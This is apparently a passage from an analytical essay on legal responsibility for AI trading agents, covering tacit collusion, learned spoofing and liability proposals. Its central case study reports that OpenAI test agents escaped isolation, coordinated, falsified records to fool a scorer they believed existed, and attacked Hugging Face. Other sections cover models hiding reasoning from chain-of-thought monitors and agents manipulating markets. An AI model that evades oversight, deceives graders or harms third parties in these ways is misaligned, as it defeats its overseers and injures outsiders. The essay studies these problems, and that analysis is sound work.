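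The two patient agents explained their prices as a way to avoid destructive price wars. When the researchers paired models of different sizes, the larger one set a high price and the smaller one followed. Economic theory predicts that unequal patience and unequal information make collusion harder, and the agents' prices changed as predicted. This is some evidence that the agents were responding to the considerations they wrote about. But Keppo and colleagues treat the written reasoning only as suggestive, and say their experiments don't identify how the agents come to collude. They argue that the price harms consumers however the agents arrive at it.

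Tran and Yu, who tested whether learning agents punish a rival that cheats, found a wide gap between what language models write and what they do. Most of the agents that wrote about price wars never fought one. Of nine models that set prices from a prompt, without any training in the market, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. On average it matched a 10% cut in full, though only two of its eight sessions looked like a cartel.

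This does not quite show that the written reasoning had no effect on the price. An agent may keep its price high to avoid a price war, and that can be its real reason even if neither it nor its rival would ever start one. A different test gives stronger evidence against the stated reasons. Tran and Yu multiplied every amount of money in the market by ten, which is like quoting prices in a smaller currency unit and changes nothing about the competition. An agent that set prices for strategic reasons should have kept the same position between the competitive price and the monopoly price. On a scale where 0 is competitive and 1 is monopoly, the price set by one small model, Qwen3-8B, fell from 1.86 to 0.98. Its price evidently depended partly on the size of the figures it was given, which is not a strategic reason.

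An agent can also earn a cartel's profits without any reasoning that would incriminate it. In one of Tran and Yu's trading markets, a small model trained against copies of itself learned to order a quantity equal to the asset's value, which its instructions gave. When noise trading was at twice the standard level, this strategy earned about 1.15 times the competitive profit, as much as a cartel would earn. The model traded the same way when it had no rival, so a complete and honest account of its reasoning would not mention a competitor. Lee and Park also reported in 2026 that language-model sellers held prices above the competitive level. An investigator who searched such agents' text for talk of collusion could easily clear a market in which customers were overpaying.

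### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 then took part in a real attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts with chains of thought. Most of the agents ran on an internal OpenAI model, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

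This case is harder than the vending simulations because the victim was real. The instructions also allowed only one way to get each answer, so the agents had not been told to do whatever it takes, and the attack did not obviously help any of them score.

Many of the exercises were impossible because the flaw that an agent was supposed to use could not produce the answer. Within hours, the agents found another way to generate correct answers. They did not simply submit them, because they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by the wrong method. OpenAI had not set up any such check, but the agents worked hard to deceive the scorer they imagined, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort.

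To find out why agents joined, the investigators had an AI system label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest period, with several labels allowed per agent. Ninety-seven expressed interest in information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Sixty-six were interested in shared infrastructure or credentials, 25 had an assignment from another agent or were dividing up the work, and 21 wanted to help their peers. Learning about the scorer was the main motive for roughly 60.

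Nothing in this suggests that the agents wanted to hurt Hugging Face. They broke in to get information, and the company's losses look like a side effect. One agent that had been coordinating much of the cheating hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the exercises. When other agents found no connection, it seemed to lose interest, although its transcript ends soon after. A false belief explains the attack better than the reward does, since an agent that understood how its score was calculated would have had no reason to attack anyone.

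Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One noted that hacking outside systems was out of scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." As in the vending simulations, the agent considered an objection and overrode it, this time mostly because others were already taking part.

Objections occasionally changed what an agent did. One agent called the activity malicious and stayed out. Another held back from an action that could have disrupted Hugging Face's running machines, though it went on using stolen credentials. A third suggested to the other agents that it email a dataset's owner to ask for access. One of them vetoed this as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get past security, and the first agent dropped the plan. This exchange is some of the best evidence in the case that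 written reasons could affect what agents did, because the agent asked the others, received an answer in words, and acted on it.

Some agents also weighed possible gains and losses in detail. One had prepared an experiment on the scorer that might have spoiled its own result. It estimated the possible benefit at less than 5% and the risk at perhaps more than 20%, and removed the experiment minutes before submitting. Another agreed to end its run early so that the others could learn something, after reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Agents often gave up their own chances like this. An OpenAI researcher suggested that training them to collaborate in other settings might explain the behaviour, but the investigators did not check this.

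Agents usually joined the attack with much less thought. Of 533 that had been active on the message board for some hours beforehand, more than 90% quickly took part. Wijk and colleagues report that agents often took up one of the tasks on offer without thinking much about whether it would help them, and without a clear account of how attacking Hugging Face would serve their purpose. A few of the 700 agents plainly weighed whether to attack, but many more seem to have joined in intentionally with little deliberation, as people join a crowd.

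These findings have a serious limitation. The transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part. They found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and it once failed to describe a plainly deceptive act as such. They could not rule out that it had misled them. They also did not have time to inspect the motive labels closely, and their check on whether agents knew the activity was unintended covered only 10 to 30 transcripts. The general picture is probably right, since so many quotations agree with it, but the counts are rough.

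### Does the reasoning produce the act?

One reason to treat an agent's written reasoning as deliberation is that it affects what the agent does. A language model produces text one piece at a time, and everything it has written so far is part of the input for the next piece. When an agent writes three paragraphs and then places an order, the order is computed partly from those paragraphs. The paragraphs also contain the options, objections and conclusion that an observer would look for in a person's deliberation. If the order matches the conclusion, it seems unreasonable to deny that the agent deliberated.

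However, written reasoning can influence a decision and still leave out the factor that decided it. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably made the difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The researchers also trained a model by rewarding it for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. It learned to exploit the hints almost every time, but in most versions of the experiment it mentioned them in fewer than 2% of its answers.

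The situation in that further experiment resembles that of a trading agent rewarded for profit. Training strengthened a way of earning reward that the model then used constantly but rarely mentioned in its reasoning. Anyone who read only that reasoning would have found a plausible argument for each wrong answer and no sign of the real reason.

How far this undermines a particular record depends on what the agent was doing. A model can use a hint without writing anything down, but it can't easily carry out a long plan that way. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that it is much harder for models to hide their reasoning when a task is difficult enough that they need the text to solve it. If so, the Hugging Face transcripts are more reliable about how the agents pursued their schemes than about why they joined, because working out a multi-step attack requires notes and deciding to go along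 with the others does not. The sentence about peers could be a justification that the model added to a decision it would have made anyway.

Training can also change what a model writes without changing what it does. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers studied a model that cheated on programming tasks and said so in its chain of thought. When they penalised it during training for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it learned to keep the intention out of the text and went on cheating. Similarly, if a firm trained its trading agent never to write about prohibited strategies, the agent might place the same orders without mentioning the strategies behind them.

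OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, which is a reason to give the Hugging Face transcripts more weight. The agents' conduct is another reason. They put great effort into falsifying the record of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contain false entries, all apparently small tests. But they showed no interest in disguising their reasoning, even though a scorer that read the whole transcript would have seen it. Wijk and colleagues suggest that training may have taught them not to worry about anyone reading it. In this unusual case, the agents' stated reasoning may be more candid than the record of their actions.

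A common reply to doubts about faithfulness is that people explain their own choices no more faithfully. Nisbett and Wilson reviewed the evidence in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, they laid out four identical pairs of stockings and asked shoppers which was the best. Forty per cent chose the pair on the far right and 12 per cent the pair on the far left. When asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have had an effect. We don't conclude from such results that people never deliberate. Keppo and colleagues make a similar point about company executives, whose private reasoning nobody can verify either.

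The reply refutes the strongest version of the objection, that a model didn't deliberate if its account of its reasons is unreliable. It doesn't show that the models deliberated, just as the courts' practice of inferring intent from conduct doesn't show that a machine can have intent. But a model's conduct can support its written account of its reasons, as when it drafts a public refusal to join a cartel while planning to match the cartel's prices, or abandons an experiment after estimating the risk.

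Investigators can also change one of a model's written reasons and let it decide again, which nobody can do with a defendant. In the invented trading case, they could run the agent 100 times from the point at which it wrote that detection was unlikely, and another 100 times with the opposite sentence in its place. If it placed the false order 80 times in the first set and 10 in the second, its choice depended on that reason. If it placed the order 80 times in both, the reason made no difference. The result would need careful interpretation, because the altered text might also make the model suspect a test. Investigators can't run this experiment on most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI deactivated the internal model after the incident and restricted access to it, even for its own researchers.

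## Who answers when neither machine nor human intended the harm

Suppose a firm trains a reactive agent on profit alone, the agent learns to spoof, and nobody at the firm notices until a regulator writes to ask about the cancelled orders. The firm's lawyer could argue as follows:

1. Spoofing requires an intent to cancel an order at the time of placing it.
2. The agent can't be guilty, because it is not a legal person.
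3. Nobody at the firm can be guilty, because nobody there intended the manipulation.
4. So nobody is guilty.

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias called this kind of result a "responsibility gap". He thought it unfair to blame the makers of a learning machine for behaviour they could neither predict nor control.

The lawyer's argument concerns only one offence, spoofing, and a firm that escapes conviction for it may still have broken rules that don't mention intent. The claim that no human intended the manipulation also needs checking, and courts have some experience of looking for human intent in a program.

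### Reading intent from a program

In *United States v. Coscia*, the prosecution could call Jeremiah Park, who had programmed the decoy orders as Coscia instructed. The program was in effect Coscia's plan written down, and Park could explain it line by line.

A program's design can show what it is for without showing who intended that use. American prosecutors also charged Jitesh Thakkar, whose company had written software for Navinder Sarao, a British futures trader who pleaded guilty to spoofing. One function moved an order to the back of the queue whenever other traders joined it, making the order less likely to fill. In 2019 the judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy, the jury could not agree on the other charges, and the prosecutors dropped the case. The function was useful for spoofing, but the prosecutors had not convinced the jury that Thakkar shared Sarao's aim.

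The Singapore Court of Appeal considered the programmer's state of mind in a contract case, *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). B2C2 traded on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange with a program that its director had largely written. He had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for when the program lacked market data. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine emptied most of the order book. The exchange's software then automatically closed some customers' positions by buying B2C2's ether at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

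Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the customers had traded by mistake and B2C2 knew it. No human at B2C2 had known about the trades when they happened, so most of the judges examined what the programmer knew, from writing the program until the trades took place. They asked whether he had realised that only somebody making a mistake would accept such a price, and had meant to take advantage of it. They found that he had not, so B2C2 won. Lord Mance dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on seeing the trades, and he thought such a trader would obviously have recognised a mistake.

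### What a learned policy takes away

The Singapore judges relied on B2C2's program being deterministic, meaning that it always produced the same output from the same input. But they could learn about its trades from the programmer's knowledge more because he had chosen the rule that produced them than because the program was deterministic. An agent that no longer explores and follows a frozen table of estimated rewards is also deterministic, yet its developer did not write the entries and may never have read them.

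The same difference would weaken a prosecution like the one against Coscia. If Park had trained a reactive agent, he could have testified only that Coscia asked for as much profit as possible, which every honest trading firm also asks for.

Yavar Bathaee set out the general problem in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018). Courts infer a person's intent from what their program does because they assume the person understood the program. If neither the developer nor the user can tell how a model reaches its decisions, its conduct is poor evidence of what either of them wanted. Causation is also harder to establish, because many legal tests limit liability to consequences somebody could reasonably have foreseen.

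Bathaee proposed a sliding scale. If a human supervises a model closely and can understand it, courts should apply the ordinary requirement of intent. The more autonomous or opaque the model, the more readily they should accept recklessness or negligence in deploying it instead. One objection is that a prosecutor would need to prove less against a firm with an opaque model than against one that had planned the same trades. Bathaee would answer that the firm is at fault for giving power to something it could not understand, but that is a different fault from manipulation and perhaps deserves a different name and penalty.

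Bathaee's argument also doesn't apply to some evidence of human intent. A developer chooses the reward, the available actions and the simulated market. If she fills the market with traders who can't learn to ignore false orders, and adds an action that keeps refreshing an order, she may have a research purpose, as Byrd did. The same choices would need more explanation at a trading firm. Her emails and her response to the test results could show whether she had hoped the agent would manipulate the market.

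### When running the agent becomes reckless

The CFTC interprets the US offence of spoofing as requiring more than recklessness. But its general rule against manipulative devices, Rule 180.1, covers reckless conduct, and most American appeal courts accept extreme recklessness as sufficient in securities fraud cases. A prosecutor could then focus on the decision to run the agent instead of on each order.

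That decision is reckless only if the people who made it knew of the risk. Their knowing that agents have learned to spoof in published experiments is weak evidence that they did, because the experimental markets differ from real ones and from each other. Test results for the firm's own agent are much stronger evidence.

Suppose developers run the agent through 200 simulated days and find a spoofing pattern on three of them. That is 1.5% of days, which a manager might dismiss. But if real trading resembles the simulation and each day is independent, the chance of at least one such day in a year of 250 trading days is

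1 − 0.985²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.98.

The manager should be almost certain that the agent will spoof, but can't predict when. Similarly, a construction company may expect somebody to die during a very large project without knowing who or when. We do not usually say that such a company kills knowingly, because the project is worthwhile and the company has taken precautions. Whether the trading firm is reckless also depends on why it runs the agent and what it did to reduce the risk.

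The firm's reasons are weaker than the builder's. Byrd's two corrections greatly reduced the detector's scores but cost the agent about two-thirds of its profit. A firm could hardly use the lost profit to justify leaving them out, because much of that profit would have come from misleading other traders. A firm that added such a correction and kept watching the agent would have a much better defence, even if the agent later found a form of spoofing that the detector missed.

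This gives firms a reason not to look. American courts treat wilful blindness as equivalent to knowledge, but the Supreme Court defined it narrowly in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011). The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. This definition would cover a manager who cancels a test because of what it might reveal, but not one who never thought of testing. The second manager would be negligent at most, unless he already knew of the risk. A regime that depended only on awareness would therefore be most lenient towards the firms that investigate least.

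### The company as defendant

It might not matter that the agent is not a legal person if the firm could be held responsible in its place. Courts regularly convict companies, even though companies have no minds either. But American federal law still requires an employee with the necessary intent, and the company is generally guilty if that employee commits the crime in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit.

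Some courts have treated a company as knowing the sum of what its employees knew. An appeal court approved a jury instruction to that effect in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). If a developer knew that the agent cancelled nearly all its large orders, and a trader knew that those orders moved the price, a court might find that the firm knew both facts. Courts have been much more reluctant to combine pieces of knowledge into an intent that no individual had.

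In 2020, the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis proposed treating a company's algorithms as part of its mind. This would help establish intent when a planning agent predicts that a false order will raise the price, because that prediction could count as the company's own. It would help much less with the reactive spoofer, which has no intent to cancel its orders that could be attributed to the company.

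### Rules that do not require intent

The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation avoids much of the problem by defining manipulation partly by its effects. Under Article 12, a person manipulates the market by placing an order that secures an abnormal or artificial price, or that gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price. The article mentions algorithmic trading and cancelled orders. The person who placed the order has a defence only if they establish that they had legitimate reasons and that the order conformed with a practice the regulator accepts.

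Under this defence, a firm has to provide legitimate reasons for what its agent did, so a firm that can't explain its agent is worse off.

Regulators can impose administrative penalties without a criminal trial. National law must allow maximum fines for companies of at least €15 million or 15% of annual turnover, and regulators can also take back the profit. Criminal liability is narrower, because the accompanying directive requires EU states to make manipulation a crime at least when it is serious and intentional. Criminal law may therefore leave nobody liable when no one intended the harm, even where a regulator can fine the firm.

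A British case from before the regulation took effect shows how an effects-based rule works. In 2017 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined the bond trader Paul Walter £60,090 for trades he had made in 2014. Walter posted high bids for Dutch government bonds, and other firms' algorithms raised their bids in response. He then sold to them and cancelled his own bids. The FCA accepted that he had not realised this was market abuse, but found that he had been negligent. Walter chose the sequence himself and knew what he was doing with each order, so the FCA did not have to decide how to treat someone who had chosen only an agent's reward.

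Intent also matters when deciding whether an order is misleading. A large buy order that anybody can trade with is, in one sense, a true signal, since somebody really will buy at that price. It is misleading partly because the trader doesn't want it to fill. The regulation lists indicators for regulators to consider, including orders that change the best available price and are cancelled before they execute, but an honest market maker's orders often do the same. An investigator can compare the circumstances in which an agent cancels, as with the reactive spoofer, but she would then be looking for something very like a purpose in its policy.

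Azzutti and Stiehl, in *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets*, a summary of a longer paper written with Wolf-Georg Ringe, argue that market abuse law may stop working for opaque autonomous agents because it relies on traditional concepts such as intent and causation. The objection about intent applies less to Article 12 than to the American ban on spoofing, but the objection about causation remains serious. If ten firms' agents react to each other within a second and the price jumps, a regulator may be unable to tell which order sent the misleading signal. Azzutti and Stiehl also note that most trading systems were still hybrids of human and machine when they wrote, so in many cases a regulator could examine a person's decisions.

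Other rules apply before any manipulation takes place. Under the EU's MiFID II directive and its technical standards, a firm must test its trading algorithms, obtain approval from a designated person before deploying them, monitor its trading for signs of manipulation, and be able to cancel all its orders at once. American brokers have similar duties to control their access to exchanges. The Securities and Exchange Commission relied on those duties to obtain a $12 million penalty from Knight Capital over its runaway server, although nobody had intended the trades.

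These duties suit learned strategies because a regulator can examine a firm's procedures without interpreting its agent. But a firm can meet all of them and still run an agent that harms people. Testing can also be superficial. In the Bank of England and FCA's October 2026 survey, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), more firms had controls on data risks before deployment than had continuing monitoring and review. For their most important systems from outside suppliers, 81% relied on contracts and the supplier's own assurances. The detailed results come from 105 firms that chose to respond, and cover all uses of AI, not just trading.

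### Competitors that never agreed

Collusion cases have a different gap, usually the lack of an agreement. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. The US Supreme Court has said repeatedly that competitors who keep prices high merely by watching each other do not break it. EU law also prohibits "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation. But the EU's Court of Justice has held that a firm may adapt intelligently to what its competitors do or seem likely to do.

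People who agree to fix prices are liable even if software carries out the agreement. In 2015 David Topkins, who sold posters online, pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing prices with competitors and writing code to carry out the agreement. In *Eturas* (2016), a Lithuanian travel booking system told agencies by electronic message that it would cap their discounts. The Court of Justice held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have colluded unless they distanced themselves, for example by objecting. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines add that a firm is responsible for its pricing algorithm much as it is for an employee. But this makes the firm liable only if the algorithm did something that would have been illegal for an employee to do.

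Two Q-learning agents can each learn to punish price cuts without exchanging messages or promises. If their owners have never communicated, it is difficult to find an agreement between them, and the same conduct by two human managers would normally be lawful. The trading agents' conduct is even further from what the law usually targets. They earn their extra profit by trading cautiously, and a firm is generally free to place a smaller order. Their orders are also genuine, so Article 12 would apply only if a regulator could show that the resulting price was artificial.

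Recent statutes mostly address a different arrangement, in which competitors use a shared system. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any methodology that two or more persons use and that draws on competitors' data to influence a price or commercial term. The law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and coercing somebody into adopting its recommended price. A separate provision makes it easier to bring a case under the state's competition law, because a plaintiff no longer has to allege facts tending to exclude the possibility that the competitors acted independently.

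The definition's phrase "any methodology" could cover a spreadsheet, and the data need not be confidential, so ordinary software that reads competitors' public prices may qualify. The prohibition applies only where there is conspiracy or coercion, but critics worry that the lower pleading standard will expose firms to expensive lawsuits just for buying the same product. Yet AB 325 doesn't cover the case that the experiments raise most clearly, in which two firms separately train their own agents. Those firms share no algorithm and have neither conspired nor coerced anybody.

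A New York law that took effect in December 2025 goes further, but only for housing. It prohibits landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the recommendation of software that combines data from several landlords, even if the landlords have not agreed with one another. Legislators could write this rule because they had identified a particular kind of data sharing they wanted to stop.

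A general rule that didn't require an agreement would be harder to write. Donald Turner, a competition lawyer and economist, explained why in 1962. Any sensible seller with few competitors considers how they will respond to a price cut. An order not to do so would require the seller to behave irrationally, and a court enforcing it would have to decide what the price should be. If responding to a competitor's price counted as an agreement, a petrol station owner could break the law by matching the price on the sign across the road.

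An investigator can test a pricing program with many different inputs to see whether it punishes price cuts, but can't search a manager's mind for the same strategy. Joseph Harrington (2018) therefore proposed prohibiting programs with certain properties, such as punishing a competitor's price cuts, whether or not their owners had made any agreement.

The forced price cuts in the collusion experiments are tests of this kind, and their results suggest that such a rule would miss a lot. Frick's most profitable agents charged high prices whatever their rival did, and Dou and colleagues' speculators in the noisy market did not react when a rival took part of their profit, so a test for punishment would catch neither. The rule might also prohibit a program that only matches competitors' prices, as many shops openly promise to do. A rule based on the resulting prices would catch all of these programs,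 but would bring back Turner's problem of deciding what the price should have been.

### Proposals and their costs

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin proposed in 2024 that the law should treat AI programs as "risky agents without intentions". They argued that the people who use a program are responsible for it, and should not owe others less care because they replaced a human agent with a machine. They therefore want courts to judge the conduct by objective standards, such as what a reasonable person would have done, or to treat the program as if it had intended the foreseeable consequences of its actions.

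An objective standard removes the advantage of delegating misconduct to something that has no mind. A spoofing agent's owner would answer for orders that a careful human trader would not have placed. But the ban on spoofing relies on intent to tell false orders from honest ones, so an objective standard needs another test, perhaps based on when an agent cancels its orders. If regulators published a fixed test, developers could train agents to pass it, and the profits of Byrd's corrected agents suggest that such agents might still be profitable. A standard based on what was reasonable in the circumstances would be harder to game but less predictable for honest firms.

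Strict liability would go further and make a firm pay for the harm its agent caused, however careful the firm had been. Supporters say the firm takes the profit and is best placed to prevent the harm, and that victims can't be expected to explain a neural network in court. Strict liability also gives a firm a reason to consider whether to use such an agent at all, whereas a negligence rule mainly encourages the firm to use it carefully.

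In the invented example, spoofing earns an average of £20 per attempt and costs the buyers £50 when it works, which is 80% of the time. If the firm always had to repay the £50, it would lose an average of £20 per attempt. But if victims discovered only one successful attempt in ten, the firm would repay an average of 0.8 × 0.1 × £50 = £4 and keep £16. Spoofing would stop being profitable only if the firm had to pay £250 per discovered case, five times the loss. A payment two years later wouldn't affect what the agent learns unless the firm included it in the reward, so the threat of having to pay can prevent spoofing only by changing what the firm's managers do.

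Bathaee objected that strict liability could discourage useful systems and favour large firms that can afford the claims. Strict liability is also hard to apply to trading, because traders lose money to each other all day in ways that nobody regards as wrongful. A court would have to separate losses caused by manipulation from losses to a trader with a better forecast, so it would still need a definition of manipulation. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, make manufacturers strictly liable for injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not for purely financial losses such as trading losses.

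In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the legal scholars Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch considered punishing the AI itself for what they called "hard AI crime", in which a machine does something that would be criminal for a person and no human is criminally at fault. They argued that this would not be absurd. Destroying or disabling a valuable system could deter its owners, and a conviction could publicly condemn the harm to the victims. The law already convicts companies, so an AI's lack of feelings need not rule out punishing it.

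The obvious objection to punishing a machine is that it has done nothing to deserve it. Abbott and Sarch thought this could be answered, for example by treating some programs as having functional equivalents of knowledge and purpose, but that answer is weakest for the reactive agents that create the gap. They also worried that making machines legal persons in order to punish them would encourage claims that machines should have rights. They ultimately recommended against punishing machines, preferring modest changes to the law for humans, including new negligence offences and a requirement to name a "responsible person" for certain systems, together with wider civil liability. The European requirement that a designated person approve a trading algorithm already comes close to naming a responsible person, though that person does not automatically answer for everything the algorithm does.

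### What supervisors expected of managers

In the 2024 speech that introduced Flo, Jonathan Hall said that the trading manager is responsible. His reason also addresses Matthias's complaint about unfairness. A manager who chooses a highly complex model over a simpler one also chooses its added unpredictability, and can't later use that as an excuse. Hall wanted firms to train their agents on the regulatory rule book, set limits on their losses, and keep a switch to turn them off. He also wanted tests of whether an agent valued compliance itself or merely avoided getting caught. An agent trained against a detector may well have learned only to avoid getting caught.

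A person can be responsible without being guilty of manipulation. Under British rules for senior managers, the regulator can penalise a manager for a firm's breach if the manager did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. This objective standard is much like the one Ayres and Balkin recommend, but applied to the person instead of the machine.

In June 2026 Breeden questioned whether that approach could last. She said that the existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that a human could not realistically check every action. She suggested that accountability frameworks might need to become more sophisticated. She also suggested research into switches that could limit or stop trading across a whole market. CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* described the speech as a potential shift after years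 in which the Bank had called existing rules sufficient. The headline is stronger than the speech, which proposed no particular rule. A market-wide switch would limit damage but would not determine who was at fault.

By the autumn, British supervisors were mostly defending their existing rules. According to Legal 500, the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told a parliamentary committee in October that the priority was to use existing powers fully. Later that month, the FCA and three other regulators stated that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the organisation that deploys it. Their statement concerned personal agents that shop or deal with businesses for their users, but the principle would apply equally to trading. The FCA also planned to extend incident reporting to significant AI failures and near-misses. Firms might never report a profitable manipulation that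 an agent has learned, because they may not recognise it as a failure.

Hall returned to the subject in *Principals and Agents*, a speech he gave on 11 November, near the end of his term on the Financial Policy Committee. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported his warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers. Hall did not call for new regulations. According to Legal 500's summary, he wanted firms to ensure that their agents comply with current rules. He presented AI agents as a new case of the old problem of delegating a task to an agent whose aims differ from one's own.

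The comparison with human delegation supports holding the manager responsible, since an employer also can't watch everything an employee does. But an employee who spoofs can go to prison, and the law relies on that threat as well as on the employer's supervision. Because a learning agent can't be imprisoned, the law has to rely on supervision alone.

Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that, in its November assessment, the committee considered the use of autonomous agents in systemically important functions still limited, and wanted safeguards to develop as firms gave agents more authority. Of the firms that answered the October survey in full, 46% had agents that could act within defined restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The committee recognised that liability and compensation were unresolved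 when automated transactions go wrong, but it raised this about agents acting for consumers, not about trading. It also noted that agents could amplify pressure on markets even if each one worked as intended. In that case there might be no faulty agent or careless manager, and a rule that makes each manager answer for one agent would not address the harm.

### Securities law after the Hugging Face attack

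The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 took place outside any market, but it was relevant to securities law. In September the lawyer Joseph A. Hall (2026) wrote that securities laws often assume an identifiable human made a decision, formed an intent and stayed in control of what followed. He had made the argument earlier that summer using cases he then treated as hypothetical, in which a system develops a manipulative strategy that no human designed, or several systems coordinate without any agreement between their deployers.

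The attack resembles those cases in that no human at OpenAI planned it, and hundreds of agents coordinated it through a channel that nobody had authorised. But the agents all worked for one company, so their coordination doesn't show that competing firms' agents would form a cartel. They also left a written record of their plans, which a table of estimated rewards does not provide. An investigator might therefore have better evidence of such agents' aims than of any human's intent, which most offences would still require.

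The more immediate consequence for trading firms is that their managers are more exposed to claims of recklessness. Before July, a manager could say with some justification that agents organising their own misconduct were known mainly from simulations. A manager who has read about the attack and then gives similar agents access to an exchange, without checking whether they can communicate, will find it much harder to deny knowing about the risk.
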